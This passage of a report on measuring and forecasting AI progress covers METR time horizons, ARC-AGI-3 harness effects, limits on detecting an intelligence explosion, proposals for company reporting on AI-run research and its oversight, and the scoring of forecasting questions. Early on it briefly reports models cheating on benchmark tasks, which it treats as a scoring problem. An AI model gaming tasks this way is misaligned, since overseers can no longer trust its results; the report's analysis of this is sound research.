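|---|---|---|
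| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | |

Each of these methods has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often the model does a job as instructed, but a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer instead of working it out. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes most of the evidence about some of the longest tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

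The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If the value doubles every four months, a forecaster who switched from one to the other would move a predicted date by at least 18 months without learning anything new about the model. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. It relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models. That may be a good judgement, but a forecaster can't use it as fresh evidence that the trend has continued.

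METR has published few time horizons since. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described its chart as having ended with Claude Mythos in May. Other researchers have kept extending the line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) projects when AI will reach time horizons of a working week, month and year. It leaves out every model with a time horizon above 16 hours, as METR does when it fits its own trend. A working year is 2,000 hours, 125 times the longest time horizon in the projection. The paper calls the resulting dates an extrapolation, not a forecast of when AI will replace existing software products.

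ARC-AGI-3 had a different problem, which was that the same model's score varied with the test software. The benchmark consists of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one set of test software and 99.9% with another.

With the Standard software, only the notes the model wrote carried over from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. These two features affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best Standard score. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*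 (2026) had already reported a large gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same two features.

ARC Prize uses the Standard software to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it, which is closer to what customers can use. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, did this when they set GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard software. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard software, which is still eight times Sol's score.

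ARC-AGI-3 can't show further progress when the Provider Adapter is used. ARC Prize said beforehand that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

### Matching the scale to the claim

Forecasts about particular tasks lose little from the lack of an agreed measure of intelligence. Suppose someone predicts that an AI system will succeed at 80% of a fixed set of 40-hour software tasks by the end of 2028. Plotting progress in hours, doublings or ECI points doesn't change whether or when the system reaches 80%. The forecaster still has to say whose working time defines 40 hours, how to score cheating, and what software the system may use. By contrast, a forecast that intelligence itself will multiply, as in Thorstad's version of the singularity hypothesis, needs a scale with a true zero.

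The time horizon is most useful for tracking progress on well-defined software tasks of up to about 16 hours, and for extending that trend by a few doublings. It can't show how many times more capable one system is than another. It is also a poor guide to messy work. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, although it was improving at a similar rate on both.

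The ECI is better for ranking systems and for comparing ones released years apart. Forecasters can also use it to look for a change in the speed of progress, one of the purposes given in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index. They should check that any change they find also appears on a fixed set of tests. Epoch AI notes that its method looks for a single date when progress speeds up, whereas a real acceleration might be gradual.

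METR's estimate of how much the rise in Anthropic's test scores has sped up also depends on how the scale's points are spaced. The true speedup is smaller than estimated if points have become easier to gain, and larger if they have become harder.

Some calculations avoid the problem because the scale cancels out, as in Cunningham and colleagues' test of whether the research loop can sustain itself. If every gain counted for twice as many ECI points, each point would add half as much research effort, and the answer would be the same. Unequal points would affect the result only if the researchers measured the effect of research on capability and the effect of capability on research at different levels of capability.

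Lewis thinks economic figures are the least bad summary of AI's progress, because a dollar of revenue has a clear meaning and people already care about it. But a trend measured in dollars can still be unsafe to extend. One reader replied that, on the current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

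## Whether an intelligence explosion could be recognised as it began

The beginning of an intelligence explosion is much harder to recognise than the end. The early part may look like ordinary progress, and most of the evidence will be inside a few companies. This is a problem for a government that wants to respond, because it can't wait until the explosion is over to decide whether it happened, as someone scoring an old forecast can.

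### What a limited record can't show

Ord concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out growth that becomes infinite on a fixed date, unless you assume a particular form for the growth law.

Imagine two laboratories whose software improves by 2% a month at first. In both, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quality of the software, so after 49.5 months the software is 100 times as good as it was at the start. Every measurement up to then would give the same result in both laboratories. The first laboratory's software then continues on the same curve, and its quality becomes infinite two weeks later. In the second, the growth rate stops rising, so the software keeps improving about sevenfold every month but its quality never becomes infinite.

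Software that has improved at a steady percentage for years could also later accelerate steeply enough to reach infinity. Ord's conditions for a singularity depend on the whole future of the process. His theorem about growth in rounds, for instance, requires infinitely many generation times to add up to a finite total. Any record contains only finitely many generation times, and their total is finite whether or not that condition holds.

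Economists' models avoid this difficulty by assuming a power law, in which the exponent is the same at every level of capability. Under that assumption, a good measurement of the exponent today will still apply in the future. Ord accepts that an exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and that one below 1 is evidence against it, but he considers this evidence limited. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten the generation time. If the measured exponent is close to 1, even a forecaster who trusts the power law will struggle to predict the outcome, because it depends on tiny differences in the exponent and measurements of AI capability are rough.

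A shrinking doubling time can also mislead. Suppose that each round of improvement takes three months, and that successive rounds multiply the software's quality by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from three months to six weeks, then to three weeks, then to 11 days. This looks like the approach to a singularity, but Ord's theorem rules one out because the rounds aren't getting shorter.

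Ord's negative result is less of an obstacle if an intelligence explosion means years of advances made in months. People could establish that such a speedup had happened without knowing whether the growth would become infinite. They would still want to know how early they could have noticed it.

### A date that stays uncertain

Li and colleagues study what an observer could learn if the growth law were known. They start from the standard model of fully automated research, with an r of 1.39 and software that initially doubles in quality every 4.5 months, but have improvements arrive at random times. Each improvement raises quality by the same percentage, and better software shortens the average wait for the next one.

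Whether growth reaches infinity in this model still depends on whether r is above 1, but randomness replaces the single date with a range of possible dates. The width of the range depends on the size of the improvements.

| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | 90% range | Chance of infinity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost none |
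| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Twofold | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Short and long waits largely cancel out if progress consists of hundreds of small improvements, but if it consists of a few breakthroughs, one long wait can move the date by many months. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts. Nobody has measured the size of a typical improvement, and researchers don't agree on what counts as one.

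As the date approaches, the uncertainty about it shrinks in months but stays just as large relative to the time left. This is because each improvement shortens all the later waits by the same percentage, so the remaining process is always a smaller copy of the whole. With twofold improvements, the average time left is 4.2 times the current average wait, and the 90% range is 2.1 to 7.1 times that wait. When the average wait has fallen to a week, infinity is about four weeks away on average, but it could easily be two weeks away or seven.

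These ranges assume that the observer knows the growth law and its parameters exactly. A real observer would start out knowing less and could narrow the range by learning more, but no amount of learning could remove the uncertainty from the random waits.

This makes a calendar date a poor basis for planning. Li and colleagues calculate when a government would have to start preparing a response that takes a year, for a 95% chance of being ready before the model reaches infinity. With twofold improvements, it would have to start while software still took at least 5.6 months on average to double. Their example begins at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late at the start.

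### How many improvements an observer needs

Li and colleagues then ask how soon an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. They make the task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer sees every improvement and exactly when it arrives, knows how often improvements arrived at the start, and knows how much each one would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer decides once which of the two is happening.

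For small improvements, the number the observer needs is approximately

n = (12 × z² / ℓ²)^(1/3)

Here z depends on the error rates the observer accepts. It is 1.645 for a 5% chance of mistaking steady growth for acceleration and a 5% chance of the opposite mistake. The quantity ℓ is the natural logarithm of the factor by which each improvement speeds up the arrival of the next.

If each improvement is 10% and the other settings are the same as before, ℓ is 0.39 × log(1.1), or about 0.037, so each improvement makes the next one arrive about 3.8% faster. The formula gives 28.6, so the observer needs roughly 29 improvements. An exact calculation gives 30. The thirtieth improvement arrives after 11.4 months on average, with 5.6 months left before infinity. By then, progress is three times as fast as it was at the start.

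The observer needs so many improvements because the early waits contain little information. A random wait can easily be half or twice its average, so nobody could notice that the second average wait was 3.6% shorter than the first. Later waits are more informative because by then the two possibilities predict very different speeds. The information in each wait grows roughly with the square of the number of improvements before it, so the total grows with the cube of the number observed. This is why the formula contains a cube root, and why an observer looking for an effect one-eighth as strong needs only four times as many improvements.

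Small improvements give the earliest warning. If each is 1%, the ideal observer needs 130 of them before announcing an explosion, but they arrive so often that this takes 6.6 months and leaves about ten months. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the observer needs nine, but the ninth arrives after 17.3 months, with 1.7 months left. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and most people would say the explosion had already happened.

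Real observers would do worse, for several reasons:

- They don't know the original rate exactly. Li and colleagues suggest, without having proved it, that an observer who has to estimate the rate needs about 1.59 times as many improvements. In the 10% example, that is about 45 instead of 29.
- They don't know how strong the acceleration would be. It could be so slight that no test of a fixed length would reliably find it, so they have to decide in advance on the smallest acceleration they want to detect.
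- They don't know when acceleration would begin, whereas the ideal observer watches from the start.
- They would probably check their data repeatedly. Someone who runs the same test after every improvement has many chances to raise a false alarm, so the 5% error rate no longer applies.
- They don't see improvements directly. They see papers, experiments and new models, and have to judge how much each one helps.

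A release of mathematical work in October 2026 illustrates the last problem. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer counting new ideas could have recorded 722, 719 or 372, and none of these counts measures how many of the results were useful. Counting ideas in AI research would be at least as hard, since companies keep many of them secret.

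Real observers also have an advantage over the ideal one, who knows only when improvements arrive. For example, they can ask researchers what is slowing their work or check whether training runs are getting shorter. Li and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to observers with such information.

### Evidence that both sides can explain

People also have to agree on what the evidence means. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on automated AI research that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025. The participants came from leading AI companies, governments, universities and civil society, and included Kapoor, who doubts that AGI will be a recognisable milestone, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project.

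Participants with strong views mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, while the other expected slower progress that would level off with AI still worse than people in some important areas. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute, because each camp's assumptions let it explain contrary evidence as temporary.

Their example of apparent slowness is that the leading models of the time struggled to use a mouse and keyboard. The slow camp could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while the fast camp could blame the software connecting the model to the computer and expect performance to jump once that software improved. Their example of apparent speed is the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. The fast camp could expect AI's work on those tasks to help automate the rest, but the slow camp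 could answer that AI had taken over tasks that are unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

Toner and colleagues also found that participants talked past one another because they had different pictures of how automation works. They describe four:

- AI makes research 20% more productive at first, then 10, 100 and 1,000 times as productive, as each gain helps to overcome the next bottleneck.
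- AI takes over more and more of the research, but ideas become harder to find so quickly that progress levels off anyway.
- AI speeds up some tasks, while others that it can't do, such as devising whole research programmes, limit the overall pace.
- AI takes over existing tasks, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work.

In all four pictures, AI does a growing share of today's research tasks, so a chart of that share can't show which picture is right, at least for a while. Other evidence might. For example, if people kept finding new kinds of work that AI couldn't do, that would support the last picture.

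The workshop took place before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, and its conclusion was only that data may be insufficient. Some evidence would be hard for either camp to explain away, such as five years of flat progress or a decade's worth of progress in one year. Evidence is hardest to interpret in the early stages, when a warning would be most useful. Each camp could make this easier by saying in advance what result, by what date, would change its mind.

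### Indicators of automated research

Toner and colleagues recommend collecting indicators despite these problems, and compare three sources. Tests of broad abilities, such as METR's time horizon, and tests of specific research tasks can give early warning, because AI can usually do a task before companies rely on it to. But test tasks are tidier than real ones. Records from inside companies describe real work but tend to show a change only after it has happened. Staff numbers could be especially slow to change, because in a fast transition people might stop mattering to the research before anyone laid them off.

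Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, having ideas and setting strategy. Full automation requires AI to do the tasks on the top rungs, but they knew of no benchmarks for having ideas or setting strategy. They also warn that data on the top rungs might show little progress until shortly before full automation. As a partial solution, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from each rung to the next.

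Companies have begun to publish their own figures. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's post gives a starting figure of under 1% in February, which is consistent with this. A more serious concern is that Anthropic used its own models to do the rating, so the index could rise because a newer model gave the same work higher ratings.

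Even an accurate figure for the share of research that AI leads doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be bigger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if AI mostly leads projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

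OpenAI reported a different figure, which Li and colleagues discuss. By mid-August 2026, its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. This measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds to the total, and one that finishes a job in half the time adds less than a slower one would. OpenAI noted that its computing power had grown over the period and that people still steered the work. Li and colleagues therefore don't treat the figure as an estimate of research labour or of r.

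Anthropic's threshold, a sustained twofold acceleration, is closer to what forecasters want to know because it refers to the pace of progress. METR's confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic includes values above and below 2, so even a study inside the company couldn't establish whether the true figure was above the threshold. Anyone applying the threshold also has to decide how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained, and how much of it to attribute to AI.

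A threshold of 2 is low enough to be useful as a warning, but it is hard to confirm in time. In the example with 10% improvements, the pace doubles after about 8.6 months on average, but the ideal observer needs 11.4 months to be confident that progress is accelerating at all.

Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They add that workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

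Kirgis and colleagues (2026) used a stricter judge in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers came out much the same. This fits the idea that AI reaches the lower rungs of the ladder well before the upper ones. Two papers are too few to support a trend, and newer models have appeared since, but other researchers could repeat the test with new papers every few months. That would measure the quality of AI's research directly, unlike running time or the share of work.

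In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), Naam reads the companies' figures sceptically. He thinks AI's performance on real research tasks inside OpenAI has been roughly flat. If AI were already accelerating its own development, he would expect to see gains there as well as in test scores and the amount of code AI writes.

His objection is a good one against anyone who treats those two measures as proof that an explosion has begun, but it is weaker as evidence that one isn't coming. In the 10% example, progress is only about a fifth faster after three months, which is too little to see in noisy data. Records of real tasks can also stay flat because people give harder tasks to better systems. To rule this out, a company could give every new model the same set of old research tasks.

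### What companies would have to report

Outsiders can't collect most of these figures. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously inside a company with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to act in the outside world. The public depends on what companies publish, and they may choose figures that attract investors. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report.

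They want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to them and to independent auditors, in three areas:

| Purpose | What companies would report |
|---|---|
| Judging how likely an explosion is | How much computing power, data, slow processes and tasks that AI can't do hold back research, and how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers |
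| Detecting the onset | How much of the research AI does, such as its share of research contributions, and how fast AI is progressing, for example in the efficiency of algorithms |
| Keeping control | How AI systems take part in important research decisions, who oversees them, how the company decides to use them more widely, and any incidents |

For the last of these areas, Chan and colleagues draw on *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which Alan Chan and four others published in March 2026. They also suggest that governments pay for independent measurement and consider placing outside inspectors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power stations. Ord would add the generation time, especially the time a company needs for its main training runs and the reinforcement learning that follows. This would be valuable because the generation time can't be inferred from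 the share of automated work or the doubling time.

Participants in Toner's workshop generally supported more transparency but disagreed about how much should be compulsory. Some of those with government experience said companies were already willing to share information informally. A strict legal duty could give company lawyers more control over what companies tell the government, and a list of indicators written into law could soon be out of date. Companies could give sensitive details to the government in private and publish a more general account. Toner and colleagues also suggest protecting employees who speak out, since most existing protections cover only reports of illegal conduct, and secretly accelerating research might not break any law.

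Reporting would not establish when an intelligence explosion had begun, because Chan and colleagues don't define its start. They write in a note that stating precisely what would count as an intelligence explosion is "tricky and remains an area for future work". Their general definition, years of advances in months or less, covers both a fourfold acceleration (two years of progress in six months) and a twelvefold one (three years in three months).

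If growth were hyperbolic, the choice between these speedups would make little difference to the date. In the 10% example, progress becomes four times as fast after about 12.7 months and twelve times as fast after about 15.6 months. But if progress became six times as fast and then levelled off, an explosion would have happened by the fourfold threshold but not by the twelvefold one. Regulators who want to use these reports as a warning therefore have to decide for themselves, before the figures arrive, what speedup counts, how long it must last and which measure of progress it applies to.

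## How the forecasts are put as questions and scored

People who write questions for forecasting sites have to make such decisions before anyone can answer. Many of their questions relate to the singularity, and small changes in wording can shift the answers by years.

### What makes a forecast gradable

Question writers check their wording with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future could answer it without asking what the writer meant. "Will AI be smarter than people by 2030?" fails, because the clairvoyant would have to ask which people, and smarter at what.

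*2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded public forecasts, shows how a specific definition can make a forecast easier to grade. Elon Musk had predicted that by 2025 AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The grader called this mostly false, but found it hard to evaluate because AI is much better at some things than others. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. The grader marked this false without difficulty.

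A question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding how it came out. Good criteria name a data source, a judge for borderline cases, and a substitute in case either becomes unavailable. The judge matters most when forecasters grade their own work. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) requires each of its yearly predictions to have a named event, a threshold and a deadline, but it still graded five of its ten forecasts from 2025 as partial hits, along with two hits and three misses. Its success rate ranges from 20% if partial hits count as misses to 70% if they count as hits, and it advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits.

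If the forecaster gave a probability, anyone can then calculate a score. The Brier score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. One forecaster in the same collection gave a 60% chance that during 2025 OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. The models didn't, so the score is (0.6 − 0)², or 0.36. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

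The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. If you believe an event has a 60% chance, you expect a score of 0.24 when you say 60%, but a worse score of 0.33 when you say 90% to sound confident. You can tell little about a forecaster's skill from one score, though, because unlikely things sometimes happen. Weather forecasters can collect hundreds of scores a year, while someone who has made a single forecast about 2045 has to wait until 2046 for their first.

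### Two kinds of general AI on Metaculus

Metaculus collects forecasts from the public and publishes the median. Metaculus gave these figures for its two best-known AI questions in 2026:

| Milestone | Median | Middle half of the forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | About 1,800 |
| First general AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | About 1,900 |

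Both milestones require a single system that can pass several tests, including a Turing test, in which judges converse with people and a machine and try to tell which is which. A copy of the first question at Our World in Data (2023) describes the tests for weakly general AI as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human". One is a Turing test of the kind used to award the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition. The tests for general AI need only be ones that some people can pass. According to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same criteria, they include a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and judges deliberately ask difficult questions.

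Improvements in AI do not necessarily make a test easier or harder to pass. One person who bet against weakly general AI on the prediction market Manifold cited the requirement for a single system and the inclusion of the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. AI companies have little commercial reason to build one system that meets every item on an old list, so the date when one does may depend partly on whether anyone tries to build it.

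Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* can be settled by a demonstration of a system that passes, or by a "confident credible statement" from its developers that it would. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote. The answer is the date on which somebody first publicly described the system. If the judges decided in 2028 that a model first described in 2026 had qualified, the arrival date for weakly general AI would be 2026, and people who had forecast 2027 would learn only then that their date was too late.

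A question can have precise criteria and still miss the milestone people care about. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* left its creator to decide, once a system had met Metaculus' criteria for general AI, whether that system deserved to be called AGI. Traders put the chance that it wouldn't at 76%, though only about seven people had traded.

Another market, Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, relied on agreement among "industry experts" to decide the outcome. One trader refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. When the market opened, Metaculus's median for weakly general AI was 18 October 2025; it is now almost two years later. The median for general AI, by contrast, was June 2033 in the autumn of 2025, according to Metaculus (2020), and moved more than two and a half years earlier over the following year.

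### How the wording changes the answer

Metaculus also has a question about the speed of take-off. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) measures it as the time from weakly general AI to the first superintelligent AI. The median forecast in late 2025 was 32.6 months, or 22.4 months with a "superintelligent oracle" as the endpoint.

These answers don't fit the dates for general AI. In October 2025 the median date for weakly general AI was October 2027. Adding the median gap of 33 months gives superintelligence in July 2030, three years before the median date for general AI, even though a superintelligence ought to pass any test that some people can pass. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 332 people had answered the question about the gap. Still, it would be a mistake to quote the three numbers together as one group's forecast.

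The forecasts of world output have a similar problem. In Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, the median forecaster expected world output to be 25% above its previous peak about 3.4 years after AGI. With AGI in June 2033, that would be late 2036. The forecasts listed with Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) are far more cautious:

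- There was a 58% chance of growth of at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI.
- The median date for output to exceed its previous peak by 30% was January 2055.
- There was a 43% chance that output would double within four years before 2050.

The 18-year gap is more likely to come from what the questions assume than from the difference between 25% and 30% growth. Anyone who answers "how many years after AGI" has to assume that such growth will happen, while someone who doubts it can answer the second question with a very late date. Different people also answered each question, and there were only about 65 to 175 of them.

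Surveys of AI researchers show the same effect on a larger scale. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. For every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance was 2116, although occupations are made up of tasks.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey had two items on an intelligence explosion. One presented the argument that once AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in under five years. About half of the respondents thought this argument had at least an even chance of being "broadly correct". The other item was about the chance that progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, after machines surpassed people at every task. The median estimates were 20% within two years and 80%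 within thirty. Someone who could see the future could answer the second item if the pace of progress were defined, but could not say whether an argument was "broadly correct", so the first item measures an attitude rather than a forecast.

### Letting opinion decide

Some question writers avoid defining AGI by letting people vote on whether it has arrived. In one market on Manifold, a six-month period begins in the first month that a majority of poll respondents think AGI has arrived. The market resolves yes if a majority think superintelligence has arrived before the period ends. The polls define neither term, and when the market opened, a third of respondents already believed that a weak form of AGI existed. The question passes the clairvoyance test because a clairvoyant would only have to look up two polls. But a shift in opinion could change the poll results without any change in AI.

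In Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?*, a take-off is fast if superintelligence arrives and causes major disruption within six months of AGI. An AI qualifies as AGI by general consensus. Traders gave a 42% chance that such a take-off would happen before 2030 and a 76% chance that it would happen after 2030 or never, which add up to 118% instead of 100%. When few people trade, they may have too little to gain from correcting an obvious mistake.

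The Forecasting Research Institute also relies on opinion, but specifies that it is the opinion of its panel of experts. It surveys the panel along with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Half of 80% is 40%, so these experts thought AGI by 2050 was somewhat less likely than not, though a journalist could easily report the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

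They are also roughly twenty years later than Metaculus's. Part of the difference must come from the definition, since the institute's AGI has to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is much harder than passing four or five tests.

Interviews can show the reasoning behind such numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who accepted. The paper defines an intelligence explosion in two ways, both of which involve each AI developing a better one faster than the last time. One definition describes the result as "exponential growth in AI capabilities". The other describes it as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension", which adds the horizon meaning of the singularity. A researcher could reasonably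 expect exponential growth but doubt that growth would be explosive and beyond our comprehension.

Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. A headline could therefore accurately report either that nearly all the researchers accept self-improvement or that most doubt an explosion. Participants used "singularity", "take-off" and "intelligence explosion" in much the same way. One defended "singularity" as an event horizon because they couldn't picture the world after building something that improved itself so quickly.

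Field and colleagues also asked which milestones would change people's minds. One participant named an AI writing 10,000 lines of code without an error. Another suggested two milestones, an AI that trains a small model almost unaided and AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. A third would look for the point at which nobody understands how the models work. These milestones could be reached years apart. One forecaster thought a tradeoff was unavoidable when setting limits for AI companies: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger.

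The interviews are good evidence of why researchers disagree, but not of how many hold each view, because ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The researchers also gave no probabilities that anyone could score later.

### Vinge's and Kurzweil's dates

The best-known forecasts of the singularity are older than these sites. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, but he gave no probability. If he was 90% sure, his Brier score will be 0.01 for a date in that range and 0.81 otherwise.

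He also predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by 2023. That date has passed, but nobody can grade the prediction yet, because someone might later show that the computers of 2023 were powerful enough and only needed better software.

Kurzweil gave 2029 as the date for machines that match human intelligence and 2045 as the date for the singularity. He expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He based this figure on calculations per second, so the world could have that much computing power in 2045 without the transformation of human life that he also predicted.

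According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, both dates seem to rest on the same reasoning about exponential progress in computing and in scanning and modelling the brain. The result in 2029 should therefore be evidence about 2045, but its strength depends on how a machine passes the test. Kurzweil expected programs that think like people to come from reverse-engineering the brain, whereas today's leading systems learned mostly from text. If one of them passes his test, he will have been right about the date partly for the wrong reason, and the result will lend less support to his argument for 2045.

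### A bet with a rulebook

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast will be judged through a bet. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet him that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000, which goes to a charity of the winner's choice. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Each man chooses one member of a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Each judge spends two hours exchanging messages with each foil and with the computer, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to pass two tests:

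- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three foils.

If there are no ties, even a computer exactly as convincing as a person would fail the second test half the time, because it would be equally likely to come first, second, third or fourth.

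A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. A computer with a 50% chance of passing each trial has an 88% chance of passing at least one of three, but only a 13% chance of passing all three. The committee could settle this beforehand by adding detailed rules. If it doesn't, a clairvoyant who knew the result of every trial might still be unable to tell who had won.

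In 2014 people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but he posted a transcript of a conversation with the chatbot and found the chatbot inadequate. The strict rules made the claim easy to dismiss. Kurzweil expected many more dubious claims before a real success.

In September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning his bet. On a related question about when an AI would first pass a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test, a quarter of the forecasts were later than December 2033, so the chance of a pass before 2030 was at most 75%. Forecasters also gave only a 12% chance that an AI would turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling things online before 2030. They evidently didn't think an AI that could pass for a person would be able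 to do everything a person can.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project has tested its scenario in more detail than Vinge or Kurzweil tested theirs. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a trade-off in writing the scenario between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and specific ones, which are useful even when any particular one is unlikely.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they compared actual progress with the progress in the scenario, so 100% means on pace and 50% means half as fast. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. To keep these from dominating the result, they first combined the predictions within each category, which gave an overall pace of 58–66%. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a higher figure, with a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

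The grade can be converted into a new date for take-off. In the scenario, take-off lasts throughout 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Some grades depend on who is grading. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the figure at 74.5%, a fifth of the predicted gain, and called progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* used a score of 82% from the end of September and called the prediction "remarkably close". It also gives a higher score for Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the 74.5% figure, perhaps because the test conditions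 differed.

Time horizons advanced at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error. Uplift had one of the lowest grades. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. Its best estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025, so the comparison showed little progress.

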